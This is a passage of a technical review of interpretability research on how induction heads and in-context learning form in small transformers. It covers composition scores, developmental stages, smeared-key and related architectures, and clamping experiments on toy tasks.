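has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the contribution to the attention score when the current token is the row's token and the source position follows the column's token. The diagonal contains the cases where these are the same token, which are the cases an induction head looks for. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Positive values mean that the head attends more to matches, on average over the vocabulary, and negative values mean that it avoids them. For random weights the trace is zero on average.

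Olsson and colleagues plotted the eigenvalue trace of this previous-token term for heads during training, next to the heads' prefix-matching scores. The trace is closer to a test for induction than a composition score is, but it is less informative about composition in general, since two heads can compose without matching identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that eigenvalues of this kind can have a positive sum even when the effect is reversed for some tokens. The trace also assumes that the earlier head attends one position back, so it can be high at a checkpoint where that head still spreads its attention over many tokens. It therefore measures whether the weights are ready for induction, not whether the model performs it.

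The software error in the original composition diagram of Elhage and colleagues came from treating the Frobenius norm of a matrix product like its trace. Moving the last matrix in a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged but can change the Frobenius norm. Their code moved the matrix anyway to save time. For an induction head and a previous-token head, it therefore measured how much the induction head's query draws on the same subspace as the data that the previous-token head moves. This measure responds strongly to induction and filters out other composition, so the first version of the diagram missed some of it.

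### A small model in five stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked K-composition scores over the training of a two-layer attention-only language model, the architecture used in the earlier studies. The model has 8 heads of size 32 per layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 3.4 million parameters. It adds positional information only to queries and keys, so its induction circuit cannot use the positional route through Q-composition. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis. They kept the learning rate constant, so unlike in Olsson and colleagues' small models, no warm-up could have influenced when the circuit formed.

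Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of the set of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the current loss shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in $k$ directions and stays flat in all others, $\lambda$ is $k/2$. A lower coefficient therefore indicates a simpler model, in the sense that fewer of its weights need precise values. They estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much higher the loss is on average.

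They place a boundary wherever the curve of the coefficient over training levels off. The calculation uses no information about attention heads, so it can't be biased toward one account of how the circuit forms. The theory behind the coefficient applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model has not reached, so they rely on the estimates being stable in practice. The positions of the boundaries also depend on how the curve is smoothed and how far apart the checkpoints are.

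The table also lists roughly how many tokens the model had seen by the end of each stage, at 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens by the end | Changes that Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 92 million | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 670 million | It starts to use positions and learns common phrases of three and four tokens; some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token; the future circuit's heads begin to compose |
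| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 870 million | The previous-token scores of two first-layer heads rise |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | These scores keep rising; the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rise; the in-context learning score falls |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change |

The fourth stage covers roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, so it ends before the phase change, which Olsson and colleagues place at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main text.

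The model seems to learn each part of the circuit after learning what that part depends on. A previous-token head has to tell positions apart, but until step 900, removing the positional embedding barely changes the loss. During the second stage, the embeddings of neighbouring positions line up, and by step 6,400 a single direction accounts for 94% of the variation among them. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens. Sharp attention to the previous token alone develops later, mostly in the third and fourth stages.

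The local learning coefficient falls during the third stage, so by this measure the model becomes simpler while its previous-token heads mature. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be related to how heads interact, but they do not establish the cause.

Their definition of the prefix-matching score also gives the wrong target, the first A instead of the B after it. A later analysis of the same model identified these two second-layer heads by the token they attend to most, and describes them as attending to the B that followed the first A. The heads are therefore real induction heads, and the definition is probably a mistake.

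### Whether composition comes first

The K-composition curves show scores between the two first-layer heads that become previous-token heads and the two second-layer heads that become induction heads, with some other heads for comparison. Hoogland and colleagues report that these four heads, which later form the induction circuit, begin to compose in the second stage. The induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads drop in later stages. They conclude that the model lays the foundations of the circuit "in advance of any measurable change in model outputs or attention patterns".

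Their own measurements contradict this if it is taken literally. In the same stage, the model's outputs change as it gets much better at predicting common three- and four-token phrases, and attention patterns change as some first-layer heads pay more attention to the previous token. The second stage lasts 5,600 steps, or more than 500 million tokens, so knowing that two changes both happen during it doesn't show which began first. If the heads whose previous-token attention rises include the two that later join the circuit, composition and the first head's attention pattern may have developed together.

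The evidence better supports the narrower claim that composition between the two layers begins at least 200 million tokens before the induction heads show their characteristic attention pattern. The second-layer heads' prefix-matching scores rise only in the fourth stage, which starts 2,000 steps after the second stage ends.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model in the same way. It began to use positions and learn the same common phrases as the two-layer model at the same checkpoint, step 900. Since a one-layer model has no later heads, learning these phrases does not require composition. The two-layer model starts to behave differently from the one-layer model only around the third stage. K-composition therefore begins in the second stage, before the model does anything that clearly needs it.

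The composition may still have been useful at the time. A second-layer head could use information about recent tokens to predict common phrases slightly better, even if a one-layer model can learn many of those phrases too. Ablating the connection at a checkpoint from the second stage, while leaving the rest of the first-layer heads' output intact, would show whether the model already relied on it.

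The weights may also change before the attention pattern does because the softmax delays the visible effect. Suppose a head attends over 100 positions, and the correct one has an attention score of $s$ while the other 99 have a score of 0. The correct position then receives a share $e^s/(e^s+99)$ of the attention.

| Score $s$ of the correct position | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
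| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4.6 | 50% |

At an attention score of 3, the head is about two thirds of the way to the score it needs to give the correct position half of its attention, but it gives that position only 17%. If the match between two heads strengthened steadily, a measure computed from the weights would start to rise well before the prefix-matching score did, although both reflect the same process. Tracking the attention scores before the softmax would help separate a real delay from this effect.

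The composition score also rises equally whether the earlier head starts writing to directions that the later head already reads or the later head starts reading directions that the earlier head already writes to. The curves can therefore show when the heads became connected, but not which head adapted to the other. Finding that out would require comparing each head's subspace at successive checkpoints with its subspace at the end of training.

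Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The first four stages appeared in the loss and learning-coefficient curves of all five runs, and the last stage split into further parts in three of them. The K-composition curves follow named heads in only one run, so the stages are better established than the claim that composition begins in the second stage. Their formula for the score doesn't subtract the random baseline, so a curve at 0.063 in their chart is at chance level and doesn't indicate weak composition.

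### Two induction heads, several thousand steps apart

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) analysed the same training run one head at a time in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They number layers and heads from 0, whereas Hoogland and colleagues number them from 1.

| Role at the end of training | Labels in Hoogland and colleagues | Labels in Wang and colleagues |
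|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 1:2 and 1:5 | 0:1 and 0:4 |
| Induction heads | 2:7 and 2:8 | 1:6 and 1:7 |

So the label 1:7 refers to an induction head in the second paper and to a first-layer head in the first. Numbering in the rest of this section starts from 0.

Wang and colleagues also measured K-composition between other pairs of heads in the run. Most of the remaining heads are what they call multigram heads, which store common phrases whose tokens need not be next to each other. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during the second stage and began to rise again only in the fourth. So the early growth in composition between the future previous-token and induction heads was not part of a general increase across all pairs. In the fourth stage, composition between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. This agrees with the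 account that an induction head first reads from several first-layer heads and later only from the ones it needs.

Wang and colleagues refined the local learning coefficient in two ways to determine when individual heads form. The first holds all weights fixed except those of one head, so the coefficient describes how precisely that head's weights need to be set. The second measures the loss on a particular kind of text instead of the general training data. On general text, the two induction heads end training with almost identical coefficients. On computer code, which often repeats variable names and syntax, head 1:6 has a much higher coefficient than head 1:7. This is consistent with ablations, in which removing head 1:6 mostly harms predictions of repeated patterns that contain punctuation and special characters.

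The coefficients on code also show that the two heads formed at different times. The curve for head 1:6 bends and peaks several thousand steps later than the curve for head 1:7. Wang and colleagues checked this order by replacing one head's output with its average over the data and tracking the in-context learning score. Whichever head they disabled, the improvement in the score coincided with the peak in the other head's coefficient.

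Two heads lower the whole model's in-context learning score at different times during the fourth stage, but this cannot be seen from the score alone. A phase change that looks like one event in a model-wide curve may therefore be several heads forming in turn, and averaging composition scores over all induction heads would hide their separate timing.

By the time head 1:7 worked, at least one previous-token head must have been recording each position's predecessor well enough to use. If head 1:6 relied on the same record, a missing previous-token head can't explain why it formed thousands of steps after head 1:7. But the two previous-token heads specialise. Head 0:1 matters most for proper nouns, and head 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces, so head 1:6 may have depended on a part of the record that developed later. Comparing the K-composition of each induction head with each previous-token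 head over the fourth stage would help to decide between these possibilities.

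## Smeared keys and other architectures that need only one head

Composition scores show when two heads become connected, but not whether the model had to wait for that connection before it could learn induction. Olsson and colleagues tested this by removing the need for the connection. They used smeared keys, a small change to the attention head that gives each position's key direct access to the preceding token. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do induction because its keys lack that information, so one layer should be enough with smeared keys. If waiting for a previous-token head delays induction, two-layer models with smeared keys should learn it sooner than ordinary two-layer models.

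### How smeared keys work

Each head gets one extra trainable number, $\alpha$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1, and the head replaces its key at position $j$ with a mixture:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}$$

When $\sigma(\alpha) = 1$, the head is an ordinary attention head. When $\sigma(\alpha) = 0$, each position has only the key of the token before it. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. Each head has its own $\alpha$, so some heads in a layer can shift their keys while others stay ordinary. Queries and values do not change.

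The new attention score is then the same mixture of two ordinary scores. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma(\alpha)$:

$$\text{score}'(d,s) = \sigma\,\text{score}(d,s) + (1-\sigma)\,\text{score}(d,s-1)$$

Shifting the keys is enough because induction needs the previous token only to choose where to attend. In X A B C A, the ordinary value at position 3 contains B. If the head shifted its values in the same way, it would attend to the right position but copy mostly A.

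Suppose a head's ordinary score is 10 when the query and the key come from the same token, and 0 otherwise. At $\sigma = 0.1$, B, at position 3, scores $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ because its predecessor matches the query. Each of the two A's scores $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ because its own token matches, and X and C score 0. After the softmax, B receives $e^9/(e^9 + 2e + 2)$ of the attention, or 99.9%. The table gives the split for other values of $\sigma$.

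| $\sigma$ | First A | B | Last A | X and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 10.6% | 78.4% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

With a matching score of $S$, B receives $e^{S(1-2\sigma)}$ times as much attention as either A. Induction therefore requires $\sigma$ below one half, and a larger $S$ makes attention shift more sharply from the A's to B as $\sigma$ falls past that point. At one half, B receives a third of the attention. If $\alpha$ starts near 0, a head that begins to match identical tokens gets part of the benefit of induction immediately, and training can then lower $\sigma$ gradually. In the two-head circuit, the same matching does not help the head find B until an earlier head records each token's predecessor.

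### What a smeared head gives up

A head set for induction can no longer select a token by that token's own content. In "keep it in", an ordinary head at "in" can attend to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". At $\sigma = 0.1$, a head with the same matrices attends to "it" instead, because the key at "it" now comes mostly from "keep". The value still comes from "it", so "keep" influences where the head attends but not what the head copies.

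K-composition avoids this trade-off. The predecessor's identity has its own directions in the residual stream, so a later head can match the predecessor by one rule and the token itself by another. A smeared head applies the same key matrix to both, so only their proportions can vary. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a B that follows an A has the same key as an A that follows a B.

A smeared key also includes information about only one previous token. In a one-layer model, a head at the end of A B C ... A B can attend to tokens that followed a B, but it cannot favor those that followed A B. Trained induction heads in ordinary models often match several preceding tokens, so a single smeared head reproduces only the simplest form of induction.

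### Results at one and two layers

Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model in the same way as their small models, alongside an ordinary control of the same size. Of the one-layer models, only the one with smeared keys went through a phase change. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. They report that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning shifted together. They plot the shift but do not state in the text how many tokens earlier it came.

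"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" states in its discussion that, with smeared keys, in-context learning forms earlier "for two-layer and larger models". The paper's Model Analysis Table, which covers every model in the study, does not support the words "and larger". It describes only a one-layer and a two-layer smeared model, and the technical notes confirm that these are the only sizes. The total of 34 models also matches this, since it consists of 24 small models trained on two datasets, six larger models, the two smeared models and their two controls.

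Olsson and colleagues rate this experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They trained no large models with smeared keys, so their rating for large models is based entirely on extrapolation.

### What follows from the experiment

An abrupt improvement in in-context learning does not require composition between heads. A one-layer model has no later layer to read a head's output, but it still went through a phase change once its heads could see the preceding token. The suggestion that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to pass information between layers therefore can't explain every case. Part of the abruptness must come from how a single induction head forms, for example from the softmax, which gives a growing match little attention until the match is strong.

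The two-layer result supports a different claim, that the need for K-composition delays induction. Both models had two layers and saw the same text, and the one that could do without a previous-token head learned induction faster. But smeared keys also double the number of heads that could become induction heads, from the 12 in the second layer to all 24, which may explain some of the speed. A second-layer head in the smeared model can also still read from a previous-token head. A small $\sigma$ in the heads that end up doing induction would show that they did not need one.

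Smeared keys may also help in ways unrelated to induction. For example, a head with shifted keys can attend from "said" to whatever token followed "Mr" and copy the surname. This improves the in-context learning score, but the head doesn't look for a repeated token. A model with shifted values and ordinary keys would be a useful control. Its heads would have the same extra information about preceding tokens, but one layer still couldn't do induction, because a head reading A would have no way to find the B that followed an earlier A.

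Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major causes of in-context learning, smeared keys would move part of the improvement earlier and leave the rest at the time of the original phase change. They consider their results consistent with induction heads being the main cause. However, the most plausible competing causes are other composing heads in large models, and a two-layer model has little room for such heads. The experiment therefore tests the rival explanation where it is least likely to hold.

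They call induction heads the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning and accept that larger models may use more than this. They also note that the mechanism could still change later in training, which the experiment does not rule out. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire in-context learning through induction without composing heads, but not that large models rely on induction for most of their in-context learning.

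Earlier work on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with model size, found that one-layer transformers do not follow the same laws as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think this may be because one-layer transformers lack induction heads. Training one-layer models with smeared keys at several sizes could test this explanation. If it is right, they should follow the same laws as the deeper models.

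### Later designs

Several later architectures also let a single layer use the preceding token. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) mixes keys and values with those of the preceding position. *Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026), a preprint from Qualcomm, shifts queries and keys. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds heads whose attention pattern follows a fixed rule. These researchers evaluated their designs mainly by performance, whereas Olsson and colleagues also tracked the attention of individual heads during training.

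| Design | Change to attention | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys (Olsson and colleagues) | Keys mix with the preceding key | Prefix-matching scores, in-context learning score and loss during training |
| KV shifting (Xu and colleagues) | Keys and values both mix with the preceding ones | Accuracy on an induction task in small models, benchmarks in large ones |
| Momentum attention (Maitra) | Queries and keys move away from the preceding ones | Accuracy on a recall task, validation loss |
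| N-gram heads (Akyürek and colleagues) | A fixed rule sets the attention pattern | Accuracy on artificial languages, perplexity on ordinary text |

### Shifting keys and values

In KV shifting attention, each head learns four numbers:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Induction corresponds to $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, so the key comes from the preceding token and the value from the token itself. With the opposite settings, a head finds a token by its content and copies the token before it. Shifting values the other way would let a head attend to A and copy the token after it. Xu and colleagues explain that they do not do this because, at the latest position, the model has yet to predict the next token.

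Their theoretical argument adds a second drawback of composition, that it takes up space in the residual stream. The two-layer construction they start from uses a residual stream with twice as many dimensions as the token embeddings, since each position must store its predecessor's identity next to its own. One KV-shifting head computes an idealised induction head exactly, with no extra dimensions. Both constructions show only what is sufficient, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that two ordinary layers need the extra width. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) contains a stronger result for depth, a proof that an ordinary one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a sufficient two-layer one.

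Xu and colleagues tested the design on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which every repeated token was followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model had difficulty learning the task. An ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with KV shifting both learned it perfectly, but the KV-shifting model learned much faster with half the parameters. The ordinary model learned no faster with four layers than with two. This agrees with the smeared-key result and also shows that extra depth does not make up for the need to compose. With the residual stream reduced to 8 dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model learned the task very poorly, in line with the argument about space.

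These experiments measured accuracy, not attention patterns, but accuracy is fairly direct evidence here. The sequences are random apart from the repetitions, so a model can predict the next token only by finding the earlier occurrence, and the shift makes this possible in a single layer.

The starting values may explain part of the speed. Xu and colleagues draw $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ at random between 0 and 1 and set $\alpha_2 = 1 - \alpha_1$ and $\beta_2 = 1 - \beta_1$. A quarter of heads therefore start with more weight on the preceding token's key and the current token's value, which is the combination that induction needs. They also note that in a model with many heads, some start close to the ideal setting and easily become induction heads. Their mathematical analysis of training covers only these mixing weights and fixes the query, key, value and output matrices to the identity.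 The head can therefore match and copy tokens from the start, whereas a real head has to learn to do both.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether KV shifting helps with a task other than induction, by having models memorise the third token that followed each of about 200 random pairs. It neither helped nor hurt at any of three model sizes, from about 800 to 50 million parameters. This is some evidence that the gains are specific to induction, but a memorisation test would not reveal other uses of shifted keys, such as a head that uses them to find surnames.

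They then trained language models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters on private data and compared them with ordinary models on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They report better performance or faster convergence at every scale they tried. We can't tell from a benchmark score which heads produce the gain, so these results support the design more than they support any account of how induction forms.

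### Shifting queries and keys with a minus sign

Maitra adds to each query and each key its difference from the preceding one, multiplied by a number $\gamma$:

$$\hat{q}_t = q_t + \gamma\,(q_t - q_{t-1}) = (1+\gamma)\,q_t - \gamma\, q_{t-1}$$

Keys change in the same way, and values stay as they are. On an associative recall task, in which the model must retrieve an item it saw paired with another, a one-layer model with this change reached 83.4% accuracy, while an ordinary one-layer model reached 1.2%, which is chance.

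Maitra's explanation of the result does not work. Induction needs to compare the current token with the token before the source. Multiplying out the shifted query and key gives this comparison a weight of $-\gamma(1+\gamma)$, which is negative for positive $\gamma$. In X A B C A, the shift therefore lowers B's attention score in a head that matches identical tokens. The proof instead relies on comparing the token before the current one with the token before the source. Maitra describes the induction condition as a match between the current and source tokens and also between the tokens before them. This condition selects an earlier copy of A, and since the values are not shifted, the head would copy A instead of B.

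The model may have succeeded another way. A head can learn to score identical tokens negatively, which makes B's score positive, and the head then attends little to either A. In X A B C A, C then scores the same as B, because the shifted query also contains C, so the head would need positional information to separate them. The accuracy figures show only that the change lets a single layer recall pairs. Attention patterns from the trained model would show whether it does so this way.

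Maitra also fitted a formula for the best $\gamma$ at different depths, $\gamma^* = 4.17 \times N^{-0.74}$, where $N$ is the number of layers. It gives about 4.2 for one layer and about 0.7 for twelve. This decrease would be expected if deeper models can get information about preceding tokens by composing heads, but it could also occur because deeper models apply the shift more times.

### Token shift and convolutions

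Other architectures mix neighbouring positions before or alongside an operation similar to attention. H3 combines a simplified form of attention with a convolution, which adds up vectors from earlier positions with learned weights. Smeared keys are a convolution over two positions, applied only to keys. RWKV, a recurrent language model, blends each position's vector with the preceding one, a step called token shift. It uses a separate mixing weight for each entry of the vector, so some entries can keep the token's own content while others hold its predecessor's. This avoids the main drawback of smeared keys, which use one weight for the whole vector.

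Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, including RWKV and H3, on a task they call in-context language learning. Each input contains 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language defined by a random set of rules, and the model has to predict which symbols may come next. With a single layer, no architecture performed above a trivial level. This does not show that a single layer of RWKV or H3 cannot do induction, because matching sequences longer than one token helps on this task. On a simpler associative recall task, every architecture except S4 succeeded with 5,000 training examples, though RWKV, H3 and other convolutional models did comparatively poorly with fewer.

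Akyürek and colleagues inspected attention patterns in an ordinary transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, and the head in layer 5 attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent symbols. For the other architectures, they used probes, small networks trained to read the frequencies of symbol sequences from a model's internal vectors. For sequences of two and three symbols, probes worked better on transformers than on the other architectures. A probe can show that a model holds this information, but not whether the model obtained it by matching earlier tokens, as an induction head does.

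### Attention fixed by rule

With smeared keys, a head still has to learn what to match, but an n-gram head has this built in. It takes the latest $n$ tokens (an n-gram) and attends equally to every earlier token that came right after the same sequence. With $n = 1$, this is the attention pattern of a perfect induction head. Training adjusts only the matrices that transform what the head copies, so the QK side of the circuit works from the first training step.

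Akyürek and colleagues inserted these heads into two architectures related to transformers, RetNet and GLA, and measured how often the predicted symbol was valid in the artificial language.

| Model | No n-gram heads | $n = 1$ | $n = 1, 2$ | $n = 1, 2, 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary transformer | 92.6% | – | – | – |

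Simple induction helped GLA a great deal and RetNet hardly at all. Both needed matches of two tokens to reach the transformer's level.

They also trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. Adding n-gram heads of all three lengths lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 4.2% in RetNet and 2.6% in GLA. Heads that matched only a single token lowered it by 0.7% in GLA, so most of the gain there came from longer matches.

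The ordinary transformer gained the most from n-gram heads, even though it can form induction heads without them. Its perplexity fell by 6.7%, which corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats per token. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that current models of this size are not good at learning the mechanism from text. The time it takes induction heads to form could also contribute. Seven billion tokens is a short training run, and in the small models of Olsson and colleagues the phase change came after 1 to 3 billion tokens, so an ordinary model might spend a substantial part of the run without induction heads. If this delay explains the gain, the gain should shrink with longer training, but it should persist if ordinary models never learn to match longer sequences as well as n-gram heads do.

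## Controlled training on small tasks: which part holds the others back

Experiments with smeared keys show what happens when a model no longer needs a previous-token head, but not how an ordinary model builds one and connects it. Similarly, the mechanistic interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating an induction head in a trained model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that it gained its ability because the circuit formed. Testing that requires intervening during training, usually many times. Several groups have therefore trained very small transformers on artificial tasks that an induction circuit can solve. They can then give the network one part of the circuit ready-made and measure how fast it learns the rest.

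### A task that requires the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits stand for labels. A separate frozen network converted the images into vectors. The model had to produce the label that followed the earlier A, here 0. Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise which label belonged to which character and had to find the label in the context, as an induction circuit does.

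Their standard setting has 50 characters and 5 labels, which gives 78,400 different training sequences. The model has 8 heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and only its final prediction counts towards the loss. Training on a million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

The loss soon plateaus at 0.69 nats (log 2), where the model gives about half the probability to each of the two labels in the sequence. It then drops abruptly to nearly zero. Accuracy reaches 99.99%, and the model also handles characters and label pairs that Singh and colleagues left out of training. During the drop, second-layer heads begin to attend more to the correct label than to the other one.

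Before the drop, first-layer heads lower the loss directly. Singh and colleagues measured this by cutting the path from the first layer to the output at each checkpoint, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Early in training the cut made predictions worse, but at the end it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. They suggest the early contribution may come from skip-trigrams. First-layer heads can therefore be useful before any later head depends on them. But the measurement covers all eight heads together, so it doesn't show whether the heads that later become previous-token heads are among the useful ones.

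### Several heads doing the same job

All eight second-layer heads come to behave like induction heads to some degree. Removing head 3, the strongest, lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points, and removing any other single head leaves it almost unchanged. Singh and colleagues also removed every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone reaches about 98% accuracy, and the other seven together reach about 98% without it.

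The heads' contributions add up, since the loss falls with each head that the researchers switch back on. But much of what the heads do overlaps, so removing one head from a trained model can make that head look unimportant.

The extra heads seem to make learning faster. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active from the start, each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but the loss dropped later than in the full model.

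Three first-layer heads attend to the previous token. Singh and colleagues tested which induction heads they feed by leaving one head active in each layer and keeping the second layer's values from the intact model.

| Previous-token head (layer 1) | Induction heads it can drive (layer 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 3 |

The strongest pair, previous-token head 2 and induction head 3, reaches 90% accuracy on its own. Composition scores also identified the most important connections but were much noisier for the rest.

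The other five first-layer heads contribute through V-composition. When Singh and colleagues removed these five but preserved the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 34%. When they removed the three previous-token heads in the same way, accuracy was 99.85%. So the induction heads use the previous-token heads to find the right label, and the other five help them copy it. V-composition contributed little in the two-layer language model of Elhage and colleagues, so small models trained on different tasks may not compose heads in the same way.

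### Supplying one part at a time

Singh and colleagues call their method artificial optogenetics, after a technique that lets neuroscientists control chosen neurons in a living brain. At every training step, they replace some of the network's activations with the values that a perfect component would produce. The remaining weights go on learning from the loss as usual. They call this clamping, and they used it on a version of the model with a single active induction head, head 3. They divide the circuit's work into five steps:

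1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's identity into the residual stream.
3. The induction head reads its queries, keys and values from the right directions in the stream.
4. It matches its query to the right key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

To supply steps 1 and 2 for the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they run the model twice. In the first run, they give the second layer A A 0 B A, replacing each label and the second character with the token before it and leaving the final A in place to form the query. They save the resulting attention pattern. In the second run, they apply that pattern to values from the original sequence, so the induction head attends to the label after A and copies that label.

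The table shows how the loss changes when different parts are supplied. Singh and colleagues give durations in iterations, but a full run has only about 31,000 weight updates, so these must be counts of training sequences.

| Supplied ready-made | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | Steps 2 to 5 | Almost the same |
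| Whole output of the previous-token head | Matching and copying by the induction head | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

Most studies track the earlier head's previous-token attention pattern, but supplying that pattern hardly changes the timing. Forcing it on all eight first-layer heads slows learning severely, probably because some of them are needed for V-composition. Supplying the head's whole output does speed up learning, but this may be partly because the clamp makes the input easier by presenting each token separately from its predecessor, whereas a real residual stream adds the two together.

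Even with a perfect previous-token head, the loss still falls abruptly, as it did in the one-layer models with smeared keys. Singh and colleagues attribute this to matching and copying still depending on each other. They conclude that the phase change comes from three interacting parts, the previous-token head, the induction head's matching and its copying, whereas earlier accounts had mostly treated copying as easy. They never train the previous-token head alone with the other two parts supplied. The evidence that this head is a separate part is that matching plateaus when the network must also learn the first layer, and hardly does when the network need not.

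### Why no single part has to be slow

To show how parts that each learn smoothly can produce a sudden drop together, Singh and colleagues use a problem with no attention in it. Three vectors must learn to reproduce a fixed product. With single numbers instead of vectors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2 ,$$

and gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, changing $a$ barely affects the loss, so $a$ hardly moves. The same holds for the other two. Suppose that all the numbers still to be learned start at 0.01 and the others already have their final value of 1. The table gives the time until the unlearned numbers reach 0.5, in arbitrary units.

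| Numbers left to learn | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| One | 0.7 |
| Two | 4.1 |
| Three | 98 |

Supplying any one of the three numbers makes the other two more than twenty times faster to learn, even though all three are equally hard. So if a network learns sooner once it has a previous-token head, this doesn't prove that head was the slowest part.

The example also shows a weakness of measurements on checkpoints. Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint from ordinary training a perfect induction attention pattern and found that copying improved abruptly across checkpoints. When they supplied the same pattern from the start of training, copying improved smoothly. In ordinary training, better copying does little to reduce the loss until the head attends to the right place, so copying improves little until matching does. A jump in a prefix-matching or previous-token score may likewise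 be caused by a change in another part of the circuit.

To find out which part causes a delay, Singh and colleagues changed the data and measured how long each part took to learn on its own. Adding characters slowed only matching, while adding labels made copying take much longer and left matching unaffected. Both changes delayed the full model's loss drop. These results mostly held across five random initialisations, although in some of them 15 labels delayed the full model no more than 10 did. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They didn't test this, and it extrapolates from at most a few dozen labels to tens of thousands of tokens.

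### What clamping has to work around

Singh and colleagues supplied the first layer by copying in weights from a trained network. The second layer learned much faster when that network had started from the same initial weights as the one they were training than when it had started from different ones. Both copied layers could do their job, but they wrote the result in different directions in the residual stream.

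The random starting weights therefore already influence which directions two heads will use to communicate. This bears on which head adapts to the other, which can't be determined from composition scores. Where the first layer came from makes a large difference, and it would make little if the later head could simply adapt to whatever directions the earlier head wrote to. The later head's starting weights must therefore restrict which directions it can learn to read quickly.

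In these experiments, the loss counts only the final prediction, so a record of each token's predecessor doesn't help until an induction head reads it. In ordinary text, the record can also help predict common phrases. Training may therefore favor previous-token heads earlier in a language model, and the three parts need not all start near zero together.

### Context against memory

Memorising is useless in Singh and colleagues' task, but it can work in the one Reddy (2024) used in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. Each sequence contains eight items with their labels, followed by a target item. Every item belongs to one of $K$ classes, and each class has one of 32 labels, which stays the same throughout training. A network can therefore learn each class's label and store it in its weights. If the context contains an item of the target's class, the network can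 also copy the label from there.

Reddy's network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier that picks the label. Items are random 63-dimensional vectors, and another 65 dimensions record the position. Reddy tested how well the network learned from context using classes that never occurred in training, and tested what it had stored in its weights using sequences that probably didn't contain the target's class.

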